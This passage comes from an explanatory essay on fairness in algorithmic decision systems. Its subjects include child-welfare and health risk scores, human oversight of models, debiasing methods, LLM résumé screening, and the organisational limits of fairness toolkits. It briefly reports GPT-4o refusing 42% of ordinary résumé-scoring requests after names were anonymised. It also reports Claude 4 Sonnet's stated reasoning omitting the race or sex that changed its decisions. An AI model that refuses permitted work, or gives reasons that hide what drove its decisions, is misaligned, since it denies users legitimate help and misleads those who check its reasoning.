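To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. This avoids the main weakness of the Allegheny studies, because a child protection agency doesn't decide which children get injured. The control group had about 17 injury admissions per 100 children during the follow-up, and the group with the score had 21% fewer, or about 13. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100, so this result on its own falls slightly short of the usual standard of 5 in 100.

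An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets that standard. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. The most striking result was for the worst 1% of outcomes, which occurred for about 15 in every 1,000 children in the control group, compared with 6 in every 1,000 when teams had the score. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Grimon and Mills hadn't planned that comparison.

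Teams with the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring families. They found an injured child in 11% of their investigations, compared with 6% for teams without the score. The children they decided not to investigate had somewhat fewer harm-related hospital visits afterward. Notes from the meetings mention custody, siblings and changes over time a little more often when the team had a score. Grimon and Mills think that seeing the family's history in one number left workers more time to consider what had changed. Almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

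### What the trial found about fairness

Without the score, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other children with similarly low scores. With it, they investigated the two groups at similar rates. The size of this drop is uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children, under 4% of the total. Once the researchers divided them by risk and by access to the score, the smallest group had 23 children. Siblings get the same decision, so those 23 could come from about ten families, and a few meetings could have changed the result substantially.

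The score also appeared to at least halve differences in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier draft had reported a highly significant result for the four groups together. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a software command that mishandled variables with the same name, and openly corrected it. The evidence on health disparities is now suggestive at best, and weaker than the evidence that children as a whole were safer.

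The trial tested the effect of adding an algorithm to human decisions, not the reverse. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires investigations of some allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams did at least about as well, though the difference was within the margin of error. The algorithm alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it. This is reasonable evidence against automation in this county, though it is an estimate rather than a trial result.

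The tool's developers supplied the scores and handled the random assignment, and they run the research programme that includes the trial. A coding error they made meant the assignment wasn't entirely random, and the analysis had to correct for family size. These are reasons to want an independent repeat. But Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance, and the developers had no control over what hospitals recorded.

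Grimon and Mills single out two design features. First, the county limited the information the model used, so workers always had important information that the model lacked. Second, workers decided in groups. The evidence for the second feature is less direct, because every decision in the trial involved a group. Larger teams showed greater gains in fairness on some measures but no clear extra gain in safety, and the county hadn't assigned team sizes at random.

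A better outcome also doesn't resolve the objections of the parents in the co-design workshops who opposed such models on principle, but it gives agencies a reason to weigh those objections against injuries that a score might prevent.

### The same kind of score can change very little

A smaller Colorado county had tested a similar tool from the same developers. Its year-long trial began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Grimon and Mills report that this trial, run by Fitzpatrick and others, found that discussions were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to show whether children were better off.

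*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of team discussions recorded during the trial, covering 207 reports at an average of about 12 minutes each. Workers accepted a score without question when it matched their own assessment and usually explained it away when it didn't, for example by saying that it put too much weight on old records. They dismissed mid-range scores as useless, and a high score changed the final decision only twice.

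The workers often had sensible objections, but they raised them only against scores they disliked. Someone who questions a score only when they disagree with it will mostly keep their own errors and any biases behind them.

The point at which teams saw the score may explain part of the difference between the two counties. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to look at it after reaching an initial view. In Grimon and Mills's trial, they saw it before they deliberated, when it could still affect what they paid attention to. Seeing the score late protects people from anchoring on it, but also makes the score easier to ignore. Nobody has tested this by randomising when teams see the score, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

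The effect of showing teams a score can also fade. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a county in the western United States where a technical limitation meant that morning teams could see a score and afternoon teams couldn't. In about 130,000 records, access to the score led teams to investigate slightly fewer low-risk children. The effect was strongest in the first months and then weakened, so an agency that evaluates a safeguard only at launch may overestimate its benefit.

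### Where discretion made things worse

In Kentucky, judges deciding on bail see a risk score and a recommendation. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that racial disparities grew after the state introduced them. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the judges' decisions were more unequal than the recommendations alone would have been, and than the judges' earlier decisions. The opposite happened in Allegheny County.

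De-Arteaga and colleagues report two causes. Judges overruled low or moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which can widen a statewide gap even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, another has 50 of each, and both release half of each group. If only the judge in the first county follows a new recommendation to be lenient, and releases 80% of each group, the statewide release rate becomes 69% for white defendants and 55% for Black defendants. Removing bias from the score or prejudice from the judges wouldn't close that gap.

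Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found a related problem in an online experiment. They asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would be arrested again or miss court, and showed some of them a risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge well how accurate the score was. It also raised their predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. The participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone was jailed. They also saw only short profiles, so they had little information they could use to improve on the model.

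*No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), gives a clear example of automation bias in hiring. In the study, 528 people chose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. With no recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some did this even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

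The participants were not choosing their own colleagues, and real recruiters might take more care. But this experiment comes closer than most to testing human oversight as a remedy for a biased model, and the oversight did not work. Participants made balanced choices until the model influenced them. Correcting the model would have helped more than adding a reviewer, since the same participants chose evenly when the recommendations were balanced.

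### What separates the good results from the bad

| Setting | What people knew that the model didn't | How they decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | The new allegation and recent events | Caseworker and supervisor, often with colleagues | Smaller racial gap than the algorithm alone |
| Grimon and Mills's trial | The new allegation and local services | Team of about five | Fewer injuries, uncertain effect on disparities |
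| Douglas County | The new allegation and local services | Team, with the score shown late | Very few decisions changed |
| Kentucky courts | Some details of the case | One judge | Larger racial gap |
| Green and Chen's experiment | Very little | One person | Score influenced predictions unevenly by race |
| Hiring experiment | Very little | One person | People copied the model's bias |

These studies differ in many ways, so the table can suggest explanations but can't prove them. The most convincing explanation is that people can correct a model when they know something it doesn't. A caseworker who knows that a child is already in custody can correct a score of 20, but someone comparing two equally good résumés has no such information and so no basis for rejecting a recommendation. An employer that gives reviewers only the model's ranking and the same résumés shouldn't expect them to make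 the outcome much fairer.

Information is only useful if people have time to consider it. The Colorado trial's benefits came mainly from complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. The longer meetings may not have caused the benefit, since complicated cases take longer anyway. But a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of recommendations an hour can't consider each one as carefully as those teams did.

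Discussion may help because colleagues question each other. Workers in Allegheny County talked over their cubicle walls about reports they were unsure of, and one caseworker valued the different backgrounds of the supervisors who checked the decisions. But teams can also agree on a mistake, and the transcripts from Douglas County show groups readily persuading themselves to disregard a score.

Oversight works only if people are free to disagree with the score, but the judges in Kentucky had plenty of that freedom and it was not enough. In Allegheny County, the racial gap shrank most where workers needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the default. Requiring staff to give a reason and get a second opinion might stop careless overrides without stopping justified ones. But if overriding becomes too much trouble, staff will accept the score.

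Blame can distort the decision as well. In the co-design workshops, caseworkers described a fear of being blamed for overruling a high score. That fear pushes them toward investigating, since they are unlikely to be punished for an unnecessary investigation. The workers in Grimon and Mills's trial faced no penalty for ignoring the tool. A recommendation can also protect people from blame. In later work on Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation to be lenient made judges more lenient in borderline cases, perhaps because they could point to it if a defendant they released was arrested again.

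An organisation can check its own overrides without waiting for more trials. It needs to record the score, the decision and the reason for any disagreement, then compare how often staff overrule the model for each group and in which direction. In Kentucky, this comparison would have shown that judges set aside favourable scores more often for Black defendants. The organisation also needs to make the comparison separately for each office, because a gap can arise when one office follows the model and another ignores it.

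## When does correcting the model work better than changing what surrounds it?

One reason to correct the model itself is that people reviewing its recommendations may copy its bias, as they tended to do in the University of Washington hiring experiment. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan made the general case for correcting models in a newspaper column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), which compared two studies of racial bias that he had co-written.

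In the first study, published in 2004, researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, half of them under distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more calls from employers. The study took months of faxing, and the average result didn't show which firms were discriminating. There was also no obvious remedy, since training people about their implicit biases has a modest effect at best.

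The second study examined a health algorithm. The researchers could test what it would do with hundreds of thousands of patients and compare the results by race. They soon had a prototype of a fix, and so did the manufacturer. Software is easier to correct than managers are, because a company can update it everywhere it runs.

Correcting a model depends on someone getting access to it, which outsiders rarely do. The reporters who investigated Amsterdam's welfare model had to send their tests to city staff. Mullainathan accepts this and makes his argument conditional on "proper regulation", which the United States did not have in 2019. Under such regulation, companies would have to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, writing with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, add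 that an algorithm makes people specify trade-offs between competing values that they might otherwise leave vague.

Critics responded quickly. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) described a split between "bias-fixers" like Mullainathan and "bias-blockers", who think AI should not be used for some high-stakes decisions. Fortune (2019) reported on a study of 19 companies that sell hiring software. The study's lead investigator, Manish Raghavan of Cornell University, said vendors might truthfully report more diversity among their customers' recruits, but that recommending more people doesn't guarantee recommending the right ones.

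### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

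At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

The software didn't use race. Its developers had trained it to predict a patient's medical costs over the next year as a stand-in for need, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, many Black patients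 have reason to distrust doctors, and some doctors treat Black patients differently.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This indicates the size of the problem but is not a forecast, because the simulation used each patient's actual health, which a working model would have to predict.

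They then trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

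Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The change also made the model better at finding illness, but somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

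The hospital's doctors did much less to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and by the paper's test, chance could easily explain the difference. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. That simulation leaves out practical limits on enrolment the doctors faced, but the gap between 19.2% and 29.2% is large enough that a better label would probably still have done more than their review.

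These results all concern who gets selected. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped the manufacturer would release an improved version of its algorithm, but they did not measure whether one made any patient healthier.

### Was that debiasing?

Changing what a label stands for counts here as system-level design, so the practitioners could claim this success. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but changed what the model was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues say the repair needed no new statistical technique for separating predictions from race.

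An engineer checking the algorithm for bias might have found none, because its scores predicted costs about right for both groups. Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, would have made matters worse. Black patients were about 12% of the sample but almost 18% of those selected automatically, so parity would have given them fewer places, even though they were sicker than white patients with the same scores.

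Mullainathan's side also has a fair claim, because the whole repair happened in software. Nobody had to change how doctors treat Black patients or how insurers pay for care. I think what we call the repair matters less than what it required: someone who knew that spending doesn't always match illness, and records of illness to train on. Homeless people and service providers found the same kind of fault in the county housing model without any technical training.

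Sometimes a team has to train a model on a flawed label, such as arrests in place of offences. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that the team may then do better by giving the model less information. Suppose two people have been arrested equally often, but one lives where police make more arrests. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained on arrests will therefore predict future offences less accurately if it knows the neighbourhood, even though it will predict future arrests more accurately.

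One rule is to leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Leaving it out provably improves predictions of the true outcome when the model's prediction is linear in that input.

They also tried leaving information out of models built on the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Both models predicted cost, but one used 150 inputs and the other used 128, omitting past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

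This is debiasing in the ordinary sense, and it made the programme fairer and better at finding sick people. The released data were a synthetic version of the hospital's records, made to protect patients' privacy, so the exact numbers could differ in practice. A bigger limitation is that someone must know, or assume, how each input relates to an outcome that nobody recorded. The justice ministry's modeller who dropped race because courts convict some groups more readily made such an assumption but could not check it.

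Software can help compare labels once people have proposed them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a measure of how differently a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the measure showed a clear gap between Black and white patients when the label was cost, but no significant gap when the label was chronic conditions. A hospital could have run that check before using the scores, but only if someone had thought of using chronic conditions as the label instead.

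### Reaching the same share of each group

Where the label is reasonable, simple corrections can work. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested them on four problems in which an organisation cannot help everyone who needs it. Johnson County in Kansas could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail. San Jose in California had too few inspectors to visit all its apartment buildings every year. El Salvador wanted to support students likely to drop out of school. For the fourth problem, the researchers used public data from DonorsChoose, a charity that raises money for classrooms, but were not working with the charity.

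Without a correction, the models had large gaps between groups in recall, the share of people in need whom the programme would reach. In Kansas, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity between older students and those of the usual age for their grade reached 250%.

The researchers corrected the model by setting a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall, while keeping the total number of places fixed. They set the cut-offs using one period's records and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to do. The gaps in recall shrank substantially. Precision, the share of selected people who turned out to need help, changed by less than one percentage point in all four problems.

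Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that precision fell so little probably because places were scarce, though they haven't tested this explanation. When places are scarce, many people just below the cut-off are almost as likely to need help as those just above it. If a programme moves 40 of its 500 places from people with a 50% chance of needing help to people with a 45% chance, it loses two correct selections on average, or 0.4 percentage points of precision. The researchers expect a larger drop where places are plentiful, or where the available information predicts need much worse for one group. More complicated methods, such as choosing a different model for each group, did no better and were less reliable for small groups.

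The result is good evidence against assuming that fairness must greatly reduce accuracy. However, it comes from predictions on past records and does not show what happened to anyone after an agency used the corrected lists. San Jose confirmed its model's accuracy in a four-month field trial, but the trial did not test whether the fairness correction helped tenants. The Kansas model predicted future jail bookings, which depend partly on whom the police arrest, so equal recall of bookings could still leave unequal recall of mental health needs.

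The correction suits these programmes because they offer help and because the agencies knew which group each person belonged to. Many of the practitioners interviewed didn't have that information.

### Telling a language model not to discriminate

An employer that rents a language model to screen résumés can't retrain it but can easily add an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions work. They gave models pairs of applications that differed only in details suggesting the candidate's race or sex, along with one of four instructions against bias, which ranged from a short reminder about discrimination law to a long, detailed set of fairness principles.

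With plain prompts, the instructions reduced the gaps in interview rates almost to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added things a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions in place, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

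The models' stated reasons didn't reveal the problem. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet reached a different decision depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks also tried editing the models from the inside. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents race. They did the same for sex. Then, as the model read an application, they moved every activation to the midpoint along each direction. For one direction, the formula is

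v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the activation's position along it and b is the midpoint. If the average position is 4 for one group and 2 for the other, every activation ends up at 3, and its other components stay the same.

Editing four open models this way brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when an application had no name but listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions. However, it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

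This is close to the comparison that the practitioner interviews lacked, because it tested an instruction to the model and an edit inside it on the same task. The edit clearly worked better. But an instruction is about the weakest change possible around a model, so the result is little evidence of how redesigning the hiring process would compare. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, and the edit covered only two racial groups and two sexes. An employer that rents its model would need the vendor to make the edit. Karvonen and Marks also describe an earlier attempt by other researchers to erase race from two smaller models, which roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt was reworded.

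### What the 2026 studies found

Later work supports the finding about instructions. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models with 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Résumés with women's names scored about 0.16 points higher than those with men's names on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard names and sex reduced the gap by about 0.02 points, which could be chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so a different one might work better. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instructions to ignore race and sex reduced bias somewhat, but also moved the models' answers further from those the same models gave without that information.

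Hoffstedde and colleagues also removed the names before the models saw the résumés, and the gap almost disappeared. This was inevitable in their experiment because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, but real applicants leave other clues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found bias across 18 models in anonymised résumés that contained subtle social and cultural markers, and asking the models for their reasons tended to increase it. Removing names also caused a problem in the Japanese study, where GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests once a privacy marker had replaced the candidate's name.

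Changing something outside the model can work better than instructing the model, though it may cause another problem. Editing the model internally has an advantage over deleting names because it can reduce the effect of clues that nobody thought to delete.

Developers can also change the model itself before anyone rents it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. These results are encouraging for technical correction, but the prompts were short and plain, and Karvonen and Marks's models had also looked fair under those conditions. Another reason for caution is that *Who Do Language Models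 Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals which influence hiring differed between groups even when the models' decisions didn't directly show it.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, when developers adapt a model to human norms and preferences, to find the source of these preferences. Post-training made the models much better at responding to qualifications. It also multiplied the advantages for women and Black candidates by about five and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. In the one family of models whose training data were fully open, the safety examples covered disability less than race or sex.

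Post-training has many purposes, so this isn't a failed attempt to equalise hiring rates, but it does complicate Mullainathan's point about software updates. Improvements and new biases in a popular model both reach every employer that uses it. Wang, Shen and Thaler note that discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority of firms, so a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. If most firms use models with the same preference, applicants have fewer alternatives. But a biased model can still be an improvement on the people it replaces. The models Wang, Shen and Thaler tested selected disabled candidates about 6% less often than others, while human employers in earlier experiments gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses.

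### Choosing among equally accurate models

A team can sometimes reduce a disparity without a special fairness method, by training many models and choosing carefully among them. Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose two models each classify 160 of 200 applicants correctly, and half the applicants are in group A and half in group B. The first model wrongly rejects 10 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the second wrongly rejects 20 from each. An employer that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second model and may never notice it exists.

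The second model is a less discriminatory algorithm. Under US law, someone challenging a practice that disadvantages a group can point to an alternative that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less disparity, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a firm can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than the one it started with, although finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

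The search takes little effort, but it has limits. In the example, the second model makes ten more mistakes on group A, so switching to it leaves some people worse off. A team that tries a thousand models may also pick one that did well on the test data by chance, so it should check its choice on fresh records. Sometimes the search turns up no good option. In the Kansas project, every uncorrected model that Rodolfa and colleagues examined in their first experiment had a significant disparity, and they needed separate cut-offs to remove it. Equal accuracy also means little if the label is wrong, because a hospital could compare a thousand models of cost without finding one that predicts illness.

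### One gap, three possible causes

Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, recommend examining every choice made in building a system and intervening at the root cause of a problem. They reviewed earlier research to see which methods exist for each stage and where methods are missing. Their paper sets an agenda and doesn't test whether teams that follow it get fairer results, but the advice is sensible. A team also has to consider cost, since several interventions might work and some need only a policy change.

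Suppose a college uses a model to find first-year students who may fail. Tutors check its flags and find that it has wrongly flagged 100 of the 1,000 students in group A who are doing well (10%) and 40 of the 200 students in group B who are doing well (20%).

The training data may contain too few students from group B for the model to learn what predicts success among them. The college can test this by training the model on half of group B's records and then on all of them. If the false positive rate is lower with all the records, collecting more will probably help. Until then, reweighting the data or using a separate cut-off for group B might narrow the gap, if the law allows it.

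The problem may instead be the label. Perhaps the college trained the model to predict who leaves before the second year, which includes students with good marks who transfer elsewhere. If students in group B transfer more often, collecting more of their records will only make the model better at predicting transfers. The college needs to stop counting transfers as failures and retrain the model.

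The main harm may instead come from what the college does with a flag. Suppose it makes flagged students drop a course. Debiasing that cuts group B's rate of mistaken flags to 10% would spare 20 students, but 120 students across the two groups would still have to drop a course they could have passed. If the college offered tutoring instead, all 140 wrongly flagged students would suffer little more than an unwanted email.

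These causes can occur together, so the college should examine the label first, because testing the effect of extra records against a bad label would give misleading results. It can stop making students drop courses without waiting for a better model. Suppose correcting the label then brings group B's rate down to 12%, while group A's stays at 10%. Group B would still have 24 wrong flags, but only four more than at group A's rate. The college may decide that closing so small a gap doesn't justify collecting more personal data.

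## Why do tools, incentives and laws keep teams working on the model?

An engineer at the college could retrain its model without asking many people, but couldn't stop staff from making flagged students drop a course. Many fixes outside a model are hard for engineers to make because somebody with authority over the service has to agree to them. Fairness software, company incentives and some laws make these fixes harder still by directing attention and effort to the model.

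### What practitioners did with a fairness toolkit

A fairness toolkit is a package of code that calculates fairness metrics and runs debiasing methods. Two of the best known are Fairlearn, which Microsoft started, and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which in 2022 offered more than 70 metrics and nine debiasing methods. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners try both for the first time. All 11 had faced fairness problems at work.

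Before an hour-long interview call, each participant received data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to help teachers decide who needed tutoring. During the call, they thought aloud as they explored the toolkits and tried to make their models fairer.

Nine of the 11 considered sex a sensitive attribute, and seven tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring columns such as sex or address. (The paper's lists of participants don't quite match, so these counts may be off by one.) None of the seven asked whether another column might contain the same information.

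Some participants also changed the problem to suit the software. Seven started by predicting a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting categories, such as pass or fail, because the toolkits supported that better. If the pass mark is 10 out of 20, a pupil heading for 9 and a pupil heading for 2 are both labelled "fail", and a teacher with one free hour can't tell from the label who needs it more. Only two participants were concerned about letting a toolkit determine what kind of model to build. Most copied the toolkits' example code, and only one tried to work out the implications of their choice of metric or sensitive attribute.

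The researchers also surveyed practitioners. Fifty-six completed at least one section, and far fewer finished. Five of the 31 who answered the question said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. Fourteen of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution.

The study by Deng and colleagues shows people reshaping a problem to fit the tool they had. It can't show that toolkits draw people away from better remedies, because the researchers had asked participants for a model. As they acknowledge, a participant who thought the school needed another tutor had little opportunity to say so.

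Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, examined the effect of the toolkits themselves. They interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom already knew one of the two toolkits studied. All 30 talked through how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The other ten then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, predicting how much patients would use medical services.

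On the first task, the newcomers didn't naturally think about unfair outputs. After the tutorial, they began to discuss which groups the model might treat worse, how the metrics conflicted, and what they could do about it. One said the toolkit had made them realise that bias could come from more than the data set.

But 12 of the 30 used the toolkit uncritically. They ran every metric without asking what it meant, or called a model satisfactory once a few numbers looked right. They included 6 of the 10 newcomers to fairness work, 4 of the 9 people with some experience and 2 of the 11 with a lot. One newcomer said, "if the toolkit correctly implements techniques, I have faith in it."

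Balayn and colleagues found no sign that the toolkits affected how people thought about wider harms, or about questions such as whether a hospital should build the model at all. That counts against both the fear that toolkits make people forget such questions and the hope that toolkits raise them. The second task had a problem that no metric would have revealed, because use of medical services depends partly on who can get care, as costs did in the hospital algorithm.

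The toolkit may not account for all of the newcomers' improvement. No group did both tasks without the tutorial, and the interviewers asked many questions about harm. One participant said the discussion had changed their thinking more than the toolkit had. A company that wants its engineers to think more broadly might therefore gain as much from an hour with a well-informed colleague as from a new toolkit, though ten people are too few to be sure.

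### Instructions for the code, but not for the meeting

Many toolkits come with advice to look beyond the code. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examines the documentation of 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them made at least partly by technology companies. The 27 include worksheets and card decks as well as software.

Several of these documents describe fairness as a social problem as well as a technical one, and urge teams to involve the people a system might harm. They give exact instructions for running a statistical test but little guidance on how to find those people or what to do if a manager dislikes what they say. One deck of cards tells every team member to raise a "pause flag" when a feature seems wrong, though doing so a week before launch could be risky for a junior designer. Only one of the 27 documents offers help with organising colleagues to gain more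 say at work.

The makers of a software package could fairly reply that they never promised code for calculating error rates would help with negotiating with a manager. IBM says its toolkit suits only a narrow set of problems and that its metrics don't capture the full scope of fairness. But another toolkit's report calls a model fair if it passes every metric, and a hurried engineer could easily send that verdict to a manager. Wong and colleagues chose their 27 toolkits for variety in 2021, so their counts don't describe the whole field, and they studied the toolkits' documents, not how people used them.

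A checklist is one way to add the missing meeting. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The researchers drafted a list covering a product's life from first idea to later updates, then revised it after two rounds of workshops.

The first item is for a team to consider who the product might harm before anyone builds it. The list has no pass marks because participants expected colleagues to game any number they had to reach. Some were wary of checklists in general. One recalled that teams had ticked through a software security checklist and wrongly thought they were secure.

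Airlines had the same trouble in the 1980s. They already used checklists widely, but pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, and such misuse led to several crashes. Researchers who investigated found that how the airline worked mattered more than the checklist. Participants in the fairness workshops thought much the same about their own companies, but most still wanted a checklist. With one, a person who raises a fairness problem is following a procedure rather than holding up the launch on their own initiative.

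The workshops didn't test whether the list made any product fairer. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, looked at how practitioners adapt such a list to their own work, since general-purpose resources often lack the detail a particular team needs.

### Who can change the product?

Practitioners in the same workshops described pressure to launch quickly. "I get paid to go fast," said one, whose competitors released something new every week. Another felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for bringing up fairness, because no step in the development process called for it. A designer had heard senior staff tell juniors to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, and thought this was easy for senior staff to say.

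Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen did this work individually rather than in a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. When one person raised unequal treatment by an algorithm, the organisation's first problem was "Whose job is this?" Some volunteers didn't know how to mention the work in their performance reviews. Holstein and colleagues also found, in their 2019 interviews, that few teams were rewarded for fairness work.

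Companies mostly acted when they feared bad publicity. Some employees learned to use that fear, asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" Otherwise, they had to describe their work using the product team's usual metrics, such as clicks or the share of customers who leave. A fix that spares a small group of users an insult may not change either metric.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Colleagues were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff had little authority or budget, so they had to persuade each product team separately, and recommendations that might delay a launch were often not adopted. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they had built. Staff from marginalised backgrounds took the greatest personal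 risks in speaking up.

Ali and colleagues use the sociological term "decoupling" for a gap between what an organisation announces and what it does. A company can publish principles and run reviews without changing any product. They cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

Most of these obstacles hinder all fairness work, including debiasing, so they don't by themselves explain why a team would work on the model rather than the wider system. Launch deadlines push a team toward the quickest fix within its control, which can be a design change. For example, a team can block a label, as Google did, faster than it can collect better data.

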